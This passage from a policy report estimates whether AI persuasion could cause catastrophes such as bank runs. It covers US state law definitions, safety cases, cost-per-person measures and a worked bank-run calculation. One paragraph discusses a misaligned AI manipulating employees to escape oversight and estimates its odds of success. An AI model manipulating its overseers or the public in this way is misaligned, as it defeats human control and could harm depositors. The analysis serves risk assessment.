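The act also excludes harm from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere. This exclusion would probably cover a bank run that a chatbot set off by pointing out losses in the bank's published accounts.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a wider definition. It covered harm that involved at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and that came about through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York makes it a crime to knowingly spread a false warning of a catastrophe or emergency when public alarm is likely. The act might therefore have covered a model that, on its own initiative, made up and spread a report of a bank's collapse, though a court would have had to decide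 whether a bank failure counts as such an emergency.

The same version addressed the objection that adults are responsible for their own choices. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and better design or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. The harm done by a saver who panics at a convincing warning might well meet that test. But the governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would align it with California's. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian definition.

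Both states define catastrophic risk by a list of routes, and persuading the public isn't on it. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for this, since making developers answer for whatever people do after reading something would threaten ordinary speech, and with a list, companies know what they have to look for. But a developer can comply fully with either law without considering how many people its model could persuade to act.

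California's law is also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold makes sense if danger grows with size, but Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model, of a size far below the threshold, about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

### What safety researchers have left to others

Research on safety cases has a similar gap. The closest work is *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), in which Rishane Dassanayake and colleagues set out a safety case for manipulation. It covers a system that an AI company uses internally and that might manipulate the company's employees to escape their oversight. In the inability part of the case, the developer argues that the system couldn't manipulate employees well enough to escape oversight, even if it tried.

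The method is useful, but its results would not apply to the public. Suppose tests show that a system can manipulate 1 per cent of the people it talks with. If a company has 100 employees with access to something dangerous, and their reactions are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the system can manipulate at least one of them, and one may be enough. Manipulating 1 per cent of a bank's depositors might do no harm or might start a run, depending on how many others follow. A company can also train its employees, monitor them and get their consent for tests, none of which it can do with the population of a country.

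Levy and colleagues (September 2026) expressly leave persuasion of the mass public to social scientists. This is partly sensible, because social scientists know how to run experiments on persuasion. But they usually ask whether an effect exists and how large it is on average. A safety case has to show how bad the effect could get, so somebody has to estimate that from the experimental results.

### People moved per dollar

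Karnofsky's 2024 tripwire for persuasion is the closest thing to an existing measure. The tripwire is a dramatic rise in the number of people a professional persuader moves to act per dollar spent.

This has two advantages over asking people to rate their opinions. It counts actions, and it allows a comparison with human professionals, whose cost is known. Suppose 2 per cent of the people who have a conversation do what the persuader wants. Each person who acts then costs $2.50 at Chen and colleagues' computing cost of five cents a conversation, and £1,150 at the £23 that a professional canvasser's conversation cost in the donation experiment. If only one person in a thousand acts, the chatbot's cost rises to $50 for each person who does.

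But these prices leave out the cost of getting people to start a conversation. That cost is nearly the whole expense for a campaign that has to advertise, but close to zero for an assistant that people already consult. The same model could trigger the tripwire in one setting and be far from it in another. A developer would have to calculate one price for the way it releases the model and another for the way a thief would use it.

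The measure also doesn't account for timing. Moving 20,000 people can cost the same whether it takes a year or an afternoon, but only the faster campaign threatens a bank. The measure leaves out people who follow others without hearing the message, unless someone observes them too. It is better suited to elections, where votes add up, than to bank runs and riots.

### A worked example

For a run, a developer can instead ask how many followers the persuader would need. Here is an invented case, using the accounting from earlier in the report. A false warning reaches 1,000,000 customers of a British bank. Because of it, an extra 2 per cent withdraw their money, at an average of £5,000 each:

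1,000,000 × 0.02 × £5,000 = £100 million

If the bank can raise £4 billion in time, the warning brings it down only if the amplification is more than 40, which means the 20,000 people who respond directly would have to grow to more than 800,000.

That sounds comfortable, but the result is sensitive to every number in it:

| Change to the example | Direct withdrawals | Amplification needed |
|---|---|---|
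| None | £100 million | 40 |
| 0.1 per cent act | £5 million | 800 |
| 20 per cent act | £1 billion | 4 |
| Average withdrawal of £50,000 | £1 billion | 4 |
| 10,000 customers reached, 20 per cent act | £10 million | 400 |
| Twice the reach, response and withdrawal, half the buffer | £800 million | 2.5 |

The range from 0.1 to 20 per cent is roughly consistent with the measured response rates for easy acts. An average of £50,000 is possible if the persuader picks out wealthier customers, and is still below Britain's deposit insurance limit of £120,000. The last row is the most worrying, because it isn't unusual for estimates in this field to be wrong by a factor of two. Four such errors in the same direction reduce the margin from 40 to 2.5.

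If the bank has two million customers, the 20,000 who respond directly are 1 per cent of them, and an amplification of 40 would mean that this 1 per cent sets off a run by 40 per cent of all customers. That would not happen if depositors behaved like the participants in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, where little changed until about a quarter of the group had switched. But at the Bank of Saga, the woman's email led to about 32,000 extra transactions. Even if she had written to 500 people and all of them had acted, that would be more than 60 transactions for each. Some customers may have made several transactions, and similar emails that led to nothing have been forgotten, but the case makes it hard to regard 40 as impossible.

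If the run succeeded, the developer would need to estimate the damage from the bank's failure separately, because the £4 billion does not measure it. That estimate could then be compared with the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework or the hundreds of billions in its Preparedness Framework. A bank of this size could fail without causing even $1 billion in damage.

### Who could supply the numbers

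A developer can measure only some of these terms.

| Term | Who is in a position to know | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | The developer, for its own service | Usage records, and trial attempts to spread one message through many accounts |
| Extra share who act | The developer and outside researchers | Experiments with consenting adults and small sums |
| Stake per person | Banks | Account records, if they will share them |
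| Amplification | Nobody in advance | Laboratory games, simulations and past runs |
| Buffer | Banks and central banks, or the police for a riot | Stress tests and exercises, with results that are partly secret |

The developer can contribute most by measuring the response rate. It could give consenting participants £50 in an invented bank, let the model try to frighten them, and count how many pay a small fee to move the money. For this to be a fair proxy, the developer should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI already does when it tests for help with weapons or hacking. It should also include people who have used the assistant for months, since they may trust it more than new users do.

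Researchers could add more participants to the same invented bank, let some of them see who is withdrawing, and count how many follow. That would give a rough idea of amplification in a group of 50 or 100. It would not show what happens when the evening news reports queues outside a real bank, and no ethics board would let researchers test this by telling a real bank's customers that it is failing. Dangerous acts are even harder to test, because researchers can ask people to sign a petition but can't ask them to set fire to a hotel, even if they planned to intervene before anyone did it.

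Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case requires the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. Showing this from trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million independent trials without a catastrophe. The argument has to rest instead on knowledge of how runs and riots work, and on limits that hold even if the response rate is higher than expected.

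Reach is the most useful of those limits. In the table of changes to the example, reaching 10,000 customers instead of a million raises the required amplification from 4 to 400 at the same 20 per cent response rate. An assistant might reach only about 10,000 customers if it discusses a bank's health only when a user asks, and if its developer notices when the same claim suddenly appears in thousands of answers. But the safety case would then depend on controlling the assistant rather than on its inability to cause a catastrophe.

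### What would support a safe conclusion, and what would undo it

A developer could reasonably conclude that its system will not cause a catastrophe through ordinary acts if it could show all of the following:

- It has named a level of harm and examined each route separately, because a result about bank runs says little about riots or vaccine refusal.
- Its experiments measured acts rather than opinions, with the most persuasive version of the model that it or an attacker could produce, and in the countries where people will use it.
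- The harm stays below the stated level even when every uncertain term takes a pessimistic value at the same time.
- The developer has rehearsed stopping a message that is spreading through its service, and has done it faster than a run develops.
- Banks, regulators or the police have confirmed the buffer, and will tell the developer when it shrinks.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A bank has strong reasons not to tell an AI company how much cash it could raise at short notice. A central bank could answer in general terms, for example by confirming that no bank above a certain size would fail if it lost 10 per cent of its deposits in a day.

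Several events should lead the developer to withdraw the conclusion, even if the model itself hasn't changed:

- The company publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, so that its limits on reach no longer apply.
- It gives the assistant new ways to reach people, such as unprompted notifications, or permission to move their money.
- A rise in interest rates or a fall in property prices weakens many banks at once.
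- Other companies' assistants begin to repeat the same claims, so that each developer's count of the people reached is too low.
- A real incident shows more people acting or following than the safety case assumed.

A developer that can't obtain the evidence can instead assume the risk is high, as companies already do for other risks. Google explains in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that when it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its thresholds, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards as though it had. OpenAI describes doing much the same out of caution. For persuasion, a developer with no good estimate of amplification would assume a high one and limit how many people its system can reach with the same message in a day.
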